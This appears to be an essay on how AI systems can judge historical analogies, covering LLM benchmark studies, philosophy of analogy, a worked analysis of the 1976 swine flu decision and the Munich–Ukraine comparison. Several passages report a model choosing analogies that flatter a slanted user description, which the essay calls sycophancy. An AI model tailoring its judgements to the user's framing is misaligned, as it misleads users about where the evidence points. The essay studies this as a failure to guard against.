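- A is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 4, of how alike the two summaries are at an abstract level. A 1 means the topics have nothing to do with each other, and a 4 means the general situations are highly similar.
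- L is the literal overlap: the number of different words the summaries share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. Very common words such as "the" don't count.
- α is a threshold, set at 0.35. Once the overlap reaches it, that dimension contributes nothing.
- w is the weight of the dimension: 0.5 for topic, 1 for background, 2 for process and 2 for result.

If GPT-4 gives the processes of two events a rating of 3 and their summaries share 10 per cent of their words, the process dimension adds 2 × 3 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 1.5 to the total. The highest possible total is 7.7, and the methods that Li and colleagues tested averaged between about 3.2 and 4.2.

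The formula penalizes shared words because Li and colleagues found that models tended to pick events involving the same countries or people, and they wanted to reward deeper similarities. But the penalty is so severe that a top rating of 4 with 30 per cent shared words contributes only 0.4 on the process dimension, while two unrelated processes with no words in common contribute 0.7. The formula therefore partly measures how original an analogy is, which doesn't help someone judge whether the comparison holds. The best precedent for a banking panic, for example, may well be the previous one in the same country.

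Li and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold by having three history undergraduates rank four candidate analogies for each of the 20 well-known events, then keeping the settings that best matched the students' rankings. The correlation was 0.72, which probably overstates how well the formula performs, because they measured it on the same rankings they used to choose the settings.

Even a perfect similarity rating would not show that the lesson of an analogy follows. Li and colleagues give the result one of the two largest weights, but in a live debate the target case has no result yet, and people are usually arguing about what it will be. If a model guesses the result, it uses its own forecast as evidence for that forecast, and if it leaves the result out, more than a third of the weight goes unused.

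The formula also has no term for causes. It scores background and result separately and adds them up, without checking whether one produced the other, so Thomas Reid's argument about life on other planets could score well. An important disanalogy lowers the score no more than a harmless one does. In early 2009, a comparison with 1929 would have scored high on topic and background. The score would have been the same whether or not central banks were free to create money, unless a one-sentence summary happened to mention it.

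In a small set of case studies in *Past Meets Present*, Li and colleagues wrote two descriptions of each controversial event from opposing viewpoints and asked a model for a historical analogy to each description. When the description presented the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as people defending the Constitution and protesting election fraud, the model offered the storming of the Bastille. When the description presented it as a violent attempt to overturn a legitimate election, the model offered the Reichstag fire. For the toppling of statues in 2020, the model offered the American civil rights movement in response to one description and China's Cultural Revolution in response to the other.

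This resembles Spellman and Holyoak's second experiment, with a model in place of the students. It also resembles sycophancy, since the verdict depends on the user's description. Checking the mapping shows that both Capitol analogies fail. The crowd at the Bastille in 1789 broadly supported the new National Assembly, which royal troops were threatening, whereas the crowd in Washington broke into the legislature while it was certifying an election. After the Reichstag burned in 1933, Hitler's government used the fire as a pretext to suspend civil liberties. The description of the riot that prompted this analogy includes no such government action. In each case the model seems to have matched the description's heroic or alarming tone and paid less attention to who did what to whom.

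Slanted descriptions did not always change the answer. The model compared Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of American surveillance secrets to the Pentagon Papers whether the description made him a defender of privacy or a traitor. The Pentagon Papers were a secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers published in 1971, and people have disagreed about that leak in much the same way. Both sides can therefore use the analogy, but neither can use it to show that they are right.

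### Finding the analogous story

Researchers have also used invented stories, whose similarities they can control, to test whether models judge analogies by more than surface likeness. In *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies*, Combs, Bihl and colleagues asked 13 models in 2024 to rank five stories by how analogous they were to a sixth. One of the five had different characters but the same causal structure. Another had the same characters and similar events, but different causal connections between them. GPT-4 did best, putting 70 per cent of the stories in the right place. Yet in 12 of the 16 sets of stories, it ranked the one with the same characters above the one with the same causal structure.

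Newer models do much better. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs, and counted two stories as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb. A model read one story and scored 20 others from 0 to 10. Some of the 20 were analogous, including some that looked nothing like the original. Others were distractors with a similar setting but a different moral.

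McGovern and colleagues measured success mainly by mean average precision. Each true analogue in the model's ranking is given a share, which is the proportion of stories from the top of the ranking down to and including that analogue that are true analogues. These shares are then averaged. If there are three true analogues and the model ranks them first, second and sixth, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/6, and the average is about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. The mean average precision is the mean of these averages over all the stories tested.

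GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82, so their rankings were roughly as good as the one in this example. Two small Llama models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, scored about 0.35. When McGovern and colleagues took one true analogue and one distractor at a time, the small models ranked the true one higher in 49 and 45 per cent of the pairs, which is no better than chance. The larger models did so in 89 per cent. A small model running on a laptop may therefore be useless for this job even if it writes about history as fluently as a larger one.

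Frontier models have improved since then, so surface likeness is probably a smaller problem for them than it was for GPT-4. But the task is also easier than judging a political analogy, because McGovern and colleagues asked only whether two stories illustrate the same proverb, not whether the proverb is true. English has proverbs that favour acting quickly and others that favour waiting, and people can write a good story for any of them. The two sides in the Gulf debate each had a similar saying, one to stop an aggressor early and the other to keep out of other people's wars. A model could match Munich to the first and Vietnam to the second without being able to tell which one applied to Kuwait.

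Understanding a lesson and applying it to a new case are also separate steps, and models can fail at either. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied simple word analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only the questions for which a model had shown it could recall both facts, then examined its internal processing when it answered wrongly. Sometimes the model had failed to identify the relation, here authorship. To test how often this caused the error, they replaced the first pair in a failed analogy with a pair from one the model had solved. This changed the answer in at most 38.4 per cent of cases. In many of the others, the model seems to have identified the relation but failed to apply it to the new item.

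Unlike the models, people mostly struggle to spot the relation but can apply it fairly easily once somebody points it out, according to earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite. So a person who explains correctly why appeasement failed in 1938 can probably say what the same mechanism would look like today, while a model's correct explanation is weaker evidence that it will get that next step right. Lee and colleagues tested open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the difference may be smaller in larger ones. It still makes sense to check separately what caused the outcome in the source case and whether the same cause is present in the target.

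### What models know about the past

None of this helps if the system has the historical case wrong. Factual errors, such as a wrong date, are easier to notice than anachronism, which means projecting present-day knowledge or attitudes onto the past. For example, Neville Chamberlain did not know in September 1938 what Hitler would do in 1939. If a system describes Munich as though he did, the agreement looks like an obvious blunder, and a leader who negotiates with an aggressor today looks more foolish than the comparison warrants.

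In 2025, language models tended to sound modern even when asked to imitate older prose. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A program trained to date prose placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, and supplying 20 sample passages instead of one did not help. They then trained a smaller model on a few hundred period passages. Experts tried to pick the one genuine passage from a set that also included three by different models. The experts picked the genuine passage 56 per cent of the time, the smaller model's 30 per cent of the time, and ordinary GPT-4o's 10 per cent of the time.

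Even raters who had studied the period found it hard to judge whether a passage was plausible for 1914. They agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time and often had to look things up. They had trouble deciding, for example, how prejudiced a writer of 1914 ought to sound. An ordinary user has little chance of catching a subtle anachronism in an AI system's account of the past.

The newest results are much better on facts. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some ask for facts, inferences or an admission that nobody knew the answer at the time. Others ask the model to write as a particular kind of person might have. In one, the model must say how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as an Indian nationalist historian would have in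 1922. That historian stressed that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject, while a British government commission of 1882 had given Macaulay the credit.

| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing from a period viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 68.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 92.3 | 71.7 |
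| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 |

The two columns use different scales. Underwood and colleagues scaled the second so that genuine period answers average 90, which makes the gap between the columns look somewhat wider than it is. They used Claude models as judges, so they did not test Anthropic's models. The questions stop at 1930 and cover only English, so the results are only indirect evidence about analogies to Munich or Vietnam, and weaker evidence still about events recorded mainly in other languages.

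The remaining weakness is that language models exaggerate whatever now seems strange about a period. When GPT-6 writes as if from a given year, a program that dates prose usually places the result within four years of the target. But the models' characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and their women are too pious. Such exaggeration could distort an analogy. If a model portrays the people of the 1930s as uniquely gullible or fanatical, no present-day movement will seem to resemble them. Giving them modern attitudes causes the opposite error, because the resemblance then seems closer than it is.

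Context helps language models. When Underwood and colleagues paired each question with the wrong date and author, GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points, most on the writing tasks. A system examining Munich will therefore probably do better to ask what a British minister could have known in September 1938 than to ask generally what people thought about Hitler.

Models are also better at spotting a bad imitation of the past than at avoiding one. Underwood and colleagues showed models their own low-scoring answers, each next to a genuine answer from the period. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, rejected their own answer 71 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A system could therefore draft its account of the source case, then check the draft for hindsight and caricature before comparing the case with the present.

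## Comparing the two cases: which likenesses matter

A system with a sound account of the past event still has to decide which likenesses to the present matter. Adding them all up gives absurd results. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "is the same colour as" works among swans the way "is the same length as" works among lines. In both cases, if one item matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to reject any rule under which every likeness adds some support to the conclusion.

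### Relations and features

The psychologist Dedre Gentner studied comparisons that work even though the two things look nothing alike. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) compares a battery to a reservoir. The comparison works because each stores energy and releases it to power something else. It doesn't matter that both may be cylinders or that they differ in size.

Gentner distinguished attributes, which belong to one thing, from relations, which hold between two or more. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they infer that electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun, not that the nucleus is yellow. They are selective about relations too. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass helps determine what orbits what and heat does not. Gentner called this preference for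 connected sets of relations the systematicity principle.

The same distinction helps in comparing Korea and Vietnam. Being in Asia is an attribute of each country. North Korea's invasion of the South was a relation between two states, and it also led the United States to send troops. George Ball's objection that South Vietnam had suffered no such clear invasion therefore weakened the comparison far more than a difference in climate would have.

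But Gentner was explaining how people interpret analogies, and a well-connected analogy can still lead to a false conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think they might live on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now, but it was probably a better place for life. Antarctica and present-day Mars are both cold, and cold makes life less likely. To use a likeness properly, we need to know whether it helps produce the outcome, prevents it or makes no difference.

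### Hesse's conditions and Bartha's tests

Mary Hesse distinguished "horizontal" likenesses between two cases from "vertical" connections within each, and she set three conditions for a good scientific analogy. The cases must share some observable likeness. In the source, the shared features must be causally connected to the further feature that people expect in the target. Finally, the cases must not be known to differ in any property or cause essential to the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. Hesse thought the comparison became unacceptable once they learned that the total amount of heat can change, because the fluid theory depended on a constant total.

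These conditions are a little too strict for science. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 ways lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Metal points attracted the laboratory kind, so he suggested that they would also attract lightning, although he knew of no cause linking this property to the other 12. But he concluded only "Let the experiment be made", and the experiment was feasible. Nobody can test a war or a banking crisis in advance, so knowing the cause matters more in a political forecast.

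Paul Bartha, a philosopher of science, also started from the connections within each case, but he allowed connections other than causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his two tests:

- **Prior association.** Somebody must be able to state a clear connection, in the source case, between the features the two cases share and the outcome.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

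One of Bartha's examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge whether this is a good guess, Bartha would take a proof of the result for rectangles, pick out the assumptions it uses and check whether each has a counterpart in three dimensions. Counting the likenesses between rectangles and boxes wouldn't tell us whether the guess is good. A historian's explanation of why something happened is much less certain than a proof, but we can also use it to find out which features to check.

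### Seven steps

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard scholars, wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for officials who tend to jump from a new crisis straight to a remedy. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises their advice. Officials should list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming, then list the likenesses and differences between the present and any past event that comes up. May thought they should keep talking until they had at least three likenesses and three differences. They should also ask what new evidence would change their minds.

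Donato's example of success is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers examined comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade and dropped them. They took more seriously the comparison between a surprise American air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against an immediate strike. But this was more than 20 years before Neustadt and May wrote down their method, and Donato accepts that it would be simplistic to credit the use of history with ending the crisis. The episode shows careful people doing something like the method without a checklist, which is weaker evidence that a checklist would help careless people.

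In *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy* (2014), Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, gives three "critical questions" for finding the weak point in an analogy. Do the cases differ in ways that undermine the likeness? Is the conclusion right even in the source case? Is there another case, also similar to the source, that calls for a different conclusion?

These ideas fit together into one procedure.

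1. **State the claim.** If the speaker is making several claims, write each one separately.
2. **Write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the target.** This comes from Neustadt and May.
3. **List the likenesses and differences.** This is theirs too, with May's minimum of three of each.
4. **Name the causal link that produced the outcome in the source.** This is Bartha's first test, applied to causes. Walton's question about the source case belongs here, because people often misremember why something happened.
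5. **Check each element of that link in the target.** Mark it present, absent or unknown. This is Bartha's second test.
6. **Name the difference that would break the link.** Walton's other two questions help to find it.
7. **Say what new fact would change the judgement.** Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question".

The system should state the claim before listing likenesses, because the claim determines which likenesses are relevant. Steps 4 and 5 are separate because language models can succeed at one and fail at the other. The system can do most of this work internally and show the user only the parts that decide the answer.

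### Swine flu in 1976

Alexander's question is named after a doctor who asked it during the American response to swine flu in 1976. That January, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught swine flu. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which by their estimate killed 20 million people, 500,000 of them American. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States.

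*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decision from files and interviews, and it refers to 1918 throughout. When officials at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare first discussed the outbreak with their secretary, David Mathews, the meeting turned to stories about that year. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard terrible stories about it from his father, a physician. Mathews sent colleagues copies of a new book on the 1918 pandemic and gave one to Ford.

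Suppose that someone had worked through the seven steps in the middle of March.

**The claim.** Mathews made the comparison in its starkest form on 15 March, when he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return that autumn and that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". His note describes the virus and predicts both that it would spread across the country and that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Officials also recommended vaccinating the whole population before winter.

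The claim had become much stronger in five days. On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on immunisation had agreed only that a pandemic was possible. Most members seem to have privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not discuss these figures. On 13 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memorandum that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths of 1918. Mathews then wrote as though both the spread and the deaths were certain.

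**Known, unclear and presumed.** Officials had the following to go on.

| List | Contents in mid-March 1976 |
|---|---|
| Known | Thirteen recruits had fallen ill with the virus and one of them had died. Blood samples suggested that up to 500 had caught it, so it was passing from person to person. Investigators had found no such spread anywhere else in the world. People under about 50 had not built up antibodies to it. |
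| Unclear | Whether the virus was spreading unnoticed. How dangerous it was, which no laboratory could then test. How many victims in 1918 had died of influenza itself and how many of bacterial pneumonia. |
| Presumed | A new strain always brings a pandemic. Pandemics come about once a decade. The vaccine is safe. The government has to decide on making the vaccine and on giving it to everyone at the same time. |

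The first two presumptions rested on very little evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg note that beyond the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, ideas about how pandemic flu had spread were mostly conjecture.

The virus was of the type that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, young adults had no protection against it, and it had spread among soldiers. Unlike in 1918, it had not spread beyond one camp, doctors had antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, and there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. These three likenesses and three differences meet May's minimum, so applying it would not have prolonged the discussion.

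Both cases involved soldiers. The 1918 pandemic had killed many young men in uniform, which made an outbreak in an army camp especially alarming. But the camp may have been a reason to expect less spread elsewhere, just as the cold on present-day Mars is a reason to expect less life there. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory, thought recruits were an unusual group and might be the only people affected.

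**The causal link.** For 1918 to happen again, a large part of the population had to be susceptible, and the virus had to spread easily in everyday life and make many people dangerously ill. Bacterial pneumonia, which no antibiotic could then treat, had added to the deaths in 1918. Walton's question about the source matters here because nobody knew how many of the 1918 victims modern medicine would have saved, so the same virus might not have caused the same disaster in 1976.

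In 1976, people were clearly susceptible to swine flu, but there was no clear sign that it spread easily, at least outside the barracks. New Jersey doctors were on the alert, and every civilian flu case they reported around Fort Dix tested as the ordinary Victoria strain. The army found no swine flu at its other camps, and the World Health Organization heard of none abroad. Dowdle warned, however, that six weeks was a short time and that the virus could reappear.

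The evidence on severity was even weaker. The advisory committee worried about one death in about a dozen cases, or roughly 8 per cent. If 500 recruits had caught the virus, the death rate was 0.2 per cent. One death is too few to support either figure. The committee agreed, however, that antibiotics would keep the death rate below that of 1918.

If the virus could not spread among civilians, the comparison with 1918 failed, however susceptible they were. On severity, the 1920s are a good answer to Walton's question about another similar case. Experts thought a virus of the same type was still circulating then but had become mild, so even a swine flu pandemic did not have to be as severe as the one in 1918.

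**What would change the judgement.** At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked how far the preparations and the disease would have to progress before the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. One reasonable reply would have been that an outbreak among civilians anywhere in the world would make a pandemic much more likely, and that a pandemic would look less likely if the Southern Hemisphere's winter, due to start in June, passed without such an outbreak.

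On this evidence, a fair assessment in March was that a pandemic was possible but unlikely, and that a repeat of 1918 was much less likely still. Committee members' private estimates ranged from 2 to 20 per cent, and Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some members may have applied the same figure separately to spread and to severity. Multiplying the two gives a rough chance of between one in 2,500 (2 per cent of 2 per cent) and one in 25 (20 per cent of 20 per cent). Members recalled their estimates for interviewers after the pandemic had failed to arrive, so they may have remembered themselves as more doubtful than they were.

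Such low probabilities did not settle whether to vaccinate. A 1 in 2,500 chance of a million deaths means an average of 400 deaths, and a 1 in 25 chance means 40,000. Mathews thought any probability above zero was enough if the government had time to act, because no politician could tell voters afterwards that 2 or 5 per cent had seemed too low to bother with. Alexander thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into the human body, especially when vaccinating 200 million people.

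Writing down the presumptions would at least have shown that there were two decisions to make, whether to produce the vaccine and whether to use it. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed an answer within about two weeks, but nobody was going to be vaccinated before the summer. CDC staff had rejected a stockpile because a vaccine takes two weeks to work, and they feared that air travellers would carry the virus across the country sooner. Alexander thought that people would move quickly once the danger was real, so an outbreak in Denver would still leave time to vaccinate Seattle. They disagreed about how fast clinics could work and how fast a virus could travel by jet, and the 1918 pandemic offered little evidence about either.

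### What happened

The pandemic never came. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million civilians. On 16 December the government suspended it to examine evidence of a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal, and did not restart mass vaccination.

This outcome fits the assessment that a pandemic was unlikely, but a single case does little to show that the procedure gives accurate answers. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the lack of civilian cases as the decisive fact, though some people saw its importance at the time. Alexander wanted to separate making the vaccine from using it, as did Martin Goldfield, New Jersey's chief epidemiologist. After Ford's announcement, CBS News reported that some doctors and health officials thought the programme premature because there was too little proof that anyone needed it.

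The serious harm came from the vaccine's side effects. Officials had presumed the vaccine was safe, and nobody warned Ford about dangerous side effects. Most of his aides later said that some of the programme's troubles, including the side effects, lawsuits and disputes over children's doses, could not have been foreseen. Neustadt and Fineberg were inclined to disagree, and thought anyone who looked hard enough could have found signs of each. Comparing the viruses of 1918 and 1976, however carefully, would have revealed nothing about the vaccine's risks. A list of presumptions would not have revealed them either, but it might have led somebody to ask about them.

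### The objection that likenesses and differences never run out

As The Strategist observes of the Munich comparison, any two events are alike in some ways and different in countless others. An analogy's defender can always find another likeness and an opponent another difference, so it may seem that whoever makes the comparison can reach any conclusion they like.

The length of the list does not matter much once the claim is clear. A feature counts if it affects the outcome the speaker is predicting, and most features don't. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) describes a similar idea from Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard, who held that the purpose of a comparison should guide which parts people match. The same difference can be decisive for one claim and irrelevant to another. Antibiotics don't stop a virus spreading, so they were no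 reason to doubt that swine flu would become a pandemic, but they were a good reason to doubt that it would kill as many people as the 1918 flu.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the causal link itself, because people can describe a cause broadly or narrowly. For example, the cause of the 1918 pandemic could be described as "a new strain that passes between people", which Fort Dix had, or as "a new strain that passes easily between civilians", which it did not. A speaker can choose whichever description gives the answer they want, and a language model that tends to agree with its user can do the same.

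Writing down the cause before looking at the target helps, but it prevents only some kinds of cheating. The experts of 1976 sincerely held the broad view, and they could point out that new strains in 1957 and 1968 had both led to pandemics. To determine which description is right, we need more than two cases, including new strains that passed between a few people and then died out. If the answer depends on which description is used, the system should say so and give the result under each.

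### Where the procedure needs judgement

No formula can determine which likenesses matter. The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule makes analogies valid and that each depends on facts about its own subject. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy, although he has spent years working out how to evaluate them. Sensible rules of thumb can also conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets reasonable because he claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about those planets. Both applied sound principles, but the steps don't determine which principle should take priority.

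Missing evidence also calls for judgement. John Maynard Keynes used the term "neutral analogy" for features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. Live political cases have many such features. In March 1976 Dowdle and Edwin Kilbourne, a leading American influenza expert, had the same reports. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely, while Dowdle reportedly doubted that a virus that the Victoria strain had outcompeted at Fort Dix would soon spread worldwide. A system that marks an element "unknown" should not then treat it as absent or, as Mathews did, as present.

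How certain an answer needs to be depends on what it will be used for. Walton and Hyra (2018) argue in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts* that nobody can evaluate an analogy adequately without considering the context in which it is used. An official with two weeks to order eggs for vaccine production could reasonably have acted on a 5 per cent chance, while a citizen who asked whether the 1918 pandemic was coming back deserved to hear that it probably wasn't. An AI system can give both the same estimate and let the official decide how large a risk justifies spending money on prevention.

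In moral comparisons, the procedure uses a principle in place of the causal link. Lawyers have long compared cases this way. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, partly because she had no chance to examine the contents. Another court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its faults. A crane is as much like a bottle of ginger beer as a lift is, but the chance to inspect mattered because the lack of one was part of the reason for holding anyone liable.

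Whether an American air strike on Cuba would have been comparable to Pearl Harbor also depends on what made Pearl Harbor wrong. If it was wrong because it came without warning, a surprise American strike would have been wrong for the same reason. But if it was wrong because nothing had justified it, the Soviet missiles in Cuba are an important difference. An AI system can explain how the answer depends on the principle, but users may have good reasons for choosing different principles.

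## Testing the lesson against other cases

Officials in 1976 could not tell how often a new flu strain led to a pandemic, because nobody knew how many such strains had died out. A political analogy usually has the same problem, since it draws a general lesson from a single past event.

A single event can't show which of its features caused the outcome, and it is poor evidence of how often similar events end the same way. Suppose we know nothing about how often a certain kind of concession leads to war, and so treat every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated rate is then (wars + 1) / (cases + 2). After one case that ended in war, the estimate is 2/3, but there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate lies anywhere between 16 and 99 per cent. After ten cases, seven of which ended in war, the estimate is still 2/3, but the 95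 per cent range narrows to between 39 and 89 per cent.

Sometimes an analogy rests on a single case whose outcome isn't yet known. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, recall that when American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on a comparison with one site, the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which they thought was the most similar. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

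### Building a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to count together, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. A system can build a reference class as follows.

1. Define the situation without using its outcome.
2. List every case that fits the definition, including the dull ones.
3. Decide what counts as the outcome and how soon it has to happen, then count.
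4. Repeat the count with a narrower definition and a wider one.

Green and Armstrong retell a story that shows why the definition matters. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to design a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and he asked his colleagues how long they would need to prepare a proposal. They guessed between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced of them about similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent of those teams had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. If he had asked only about finished curricula, he would have learned that such projects are slow but not that many of them fail.

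For Munich, "a democracy appeases an insatiable aggressor" is a bad definition of a comparable case, because we only know that an aggressor was insatiable from what it did afterwards. "A state gives up territory to a stronger neighbour that is threatening or fighting it" is better, since an observer could have applied it on the day of the agreement.

Outcomes can also be hard to classify. Finland gave up land to the Soviet Union in March 1940 and was at war with it again 15 months later. It is debatable whether that concession had failed, because Finland entered the new war alongside Germany, which had just invaded the Soviet Union. Finland gave up more land in 1944, and that case is easy to classify because the Soviet Union did not attack it again. A system that decides such cases one at a time, after seeing which answer would suit the user, can produce almost any base rate.

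### Famous cases and the choice of class

People remember concessions that ended in disaster more easily than those that worked, which may leave little to remember. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that selective concessions slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Habsburg Spain hastened its own decline by fighting for its reputation at any cost. Yet hardly anyone compares a proposed war to Habsburg Spain's. A language model asked for examples of appeasement will probably have the same bias, because people have written much more about Munich than about successful concessions. It is safer to start from a list compiled for another purpose, or to go through one region and period systematically.

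The list also has to include states that refused to concede. If war followed 40 per cent of concessions but 60 per cent of refusals, the 40 per cent figure would not be an argument against conceding. Even then the comparison is rough, because states that concede are often weaker to begin with.

A harder problem is that every event belongs to many classes, and the base rate may differ in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A peace agreement between Ukraine and Russia would be a territorial settlement, an agreement with a nuclear power, and an agreement with a government that has broken earlier ones. A wide class has many members, but they differ from the present case in important ways. Narrowing the class makes its members more similar to the present case but may leave only three or four. No rule identifies the right class, though an AI system can rule out classes that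 are defined by the outcome or that leave out a known cause. The choice among the remaining classes hardly matters if their base rates are similar, but the system should tell the user if they differ.

### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong developed a method for forecasting from several cases at once, which they called structured analogies. It has five steps.

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the present situation, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases, and preferably lists the possible outcomes.
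2. The administrator recruits experts likely to know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule fixed in advance. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

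One expert forecasting the outcome of a hostile bid for a telephone company, for example, rated a bank takeover 8 for similarity, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3. The outcome of the bank takeover corresponded to the bid succeeding at about the original offer price, so that became the forecast.

Green and Armstrong tested the method by emailing experts on conflict and forecasting descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. Each description was at most two pages long and came with three to six possible outcomes. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a sit-in by artists and a threatened strike by professional athletes. Only one was between states, with a country threatening to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam.

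| Forecasts | Average accuracy across the eight conflicts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement (106 forecasts) | 32% |
| Structured analogies (97 forecasts) | 46% |
| Structured analogies from experts who gave two or more (44 forecasts) | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest one (23 forecasts) | 60% |

Structured forecasts did better than unaided ones in seven of the eight conflicts. In the dispute over the dam, 11 of 12 structured forecasts were right, compared with four of eight unaided ones. Part of the gain came from using a rule, rather than the experts' judgment, to turn their analogies into a prediction. In 22 cases experts made a prediction that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25 per cent of those predictions were right. The rule would have got 45 per cent right from the same analogies.

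These results are encouraging but far from conclusive. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they classed 44 forecasts as unaided judgement because the experts could think of no analogy. The structured group therefore included only people who had thought of an analogy, and they may have understood the conflicts better. However, experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse with the method than those with less experience, which counts against that explanation. Eight conflicts is also a small sample, and a single case about a dam provides almost no evidence about wars.

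When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies and counted them in four different ways, accuracy fell to 39 or 40 per cent, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on base rates alone. Using the closest case worked better than counting many loose ones, provided the experts had looked for several before choosing. An AI system can list many analogies in seconds, but it has no direct experience of any of them, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't apply to it.

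### What Ukraine would be giving up

In April 2025, when President Trump was proposing that Ukraine give up territory for peace, critics cited Munich. As The Strategist put their argument, Russian assurances would be no more trustworthy than Hitler's had been. Stated precisely, the lesson contains a prediction and a comparison:

- If Ukraine gives up territory for peace, Russia will attack it or another European country again within, say, five years.
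- Such an attack is more likely after a concession than after a refusal.

People who cite Munich often state only the prediction, but their advice also depends on the comparison. They also need to say which concession they mean, because negotiators have discussed several. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) described an American plan from October 2026 under which Ukraine would abandon its bid to join NATO and receive investment and European Union membership. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026) reported that in November American negotiators suggested changing the boundaries of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, which would let Putin claim all of Donbas on paper while Ukraine kept the cities it held. The Moscow Times's Russian service reported that Ukraine did not accept. *Ukraine War, Day 1,725* (Lucas, 2026)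 recorded that days later President Volodymyr Zelensky said Trump's envoys had proposed that Ukraine give up territory in return for NATO membership.

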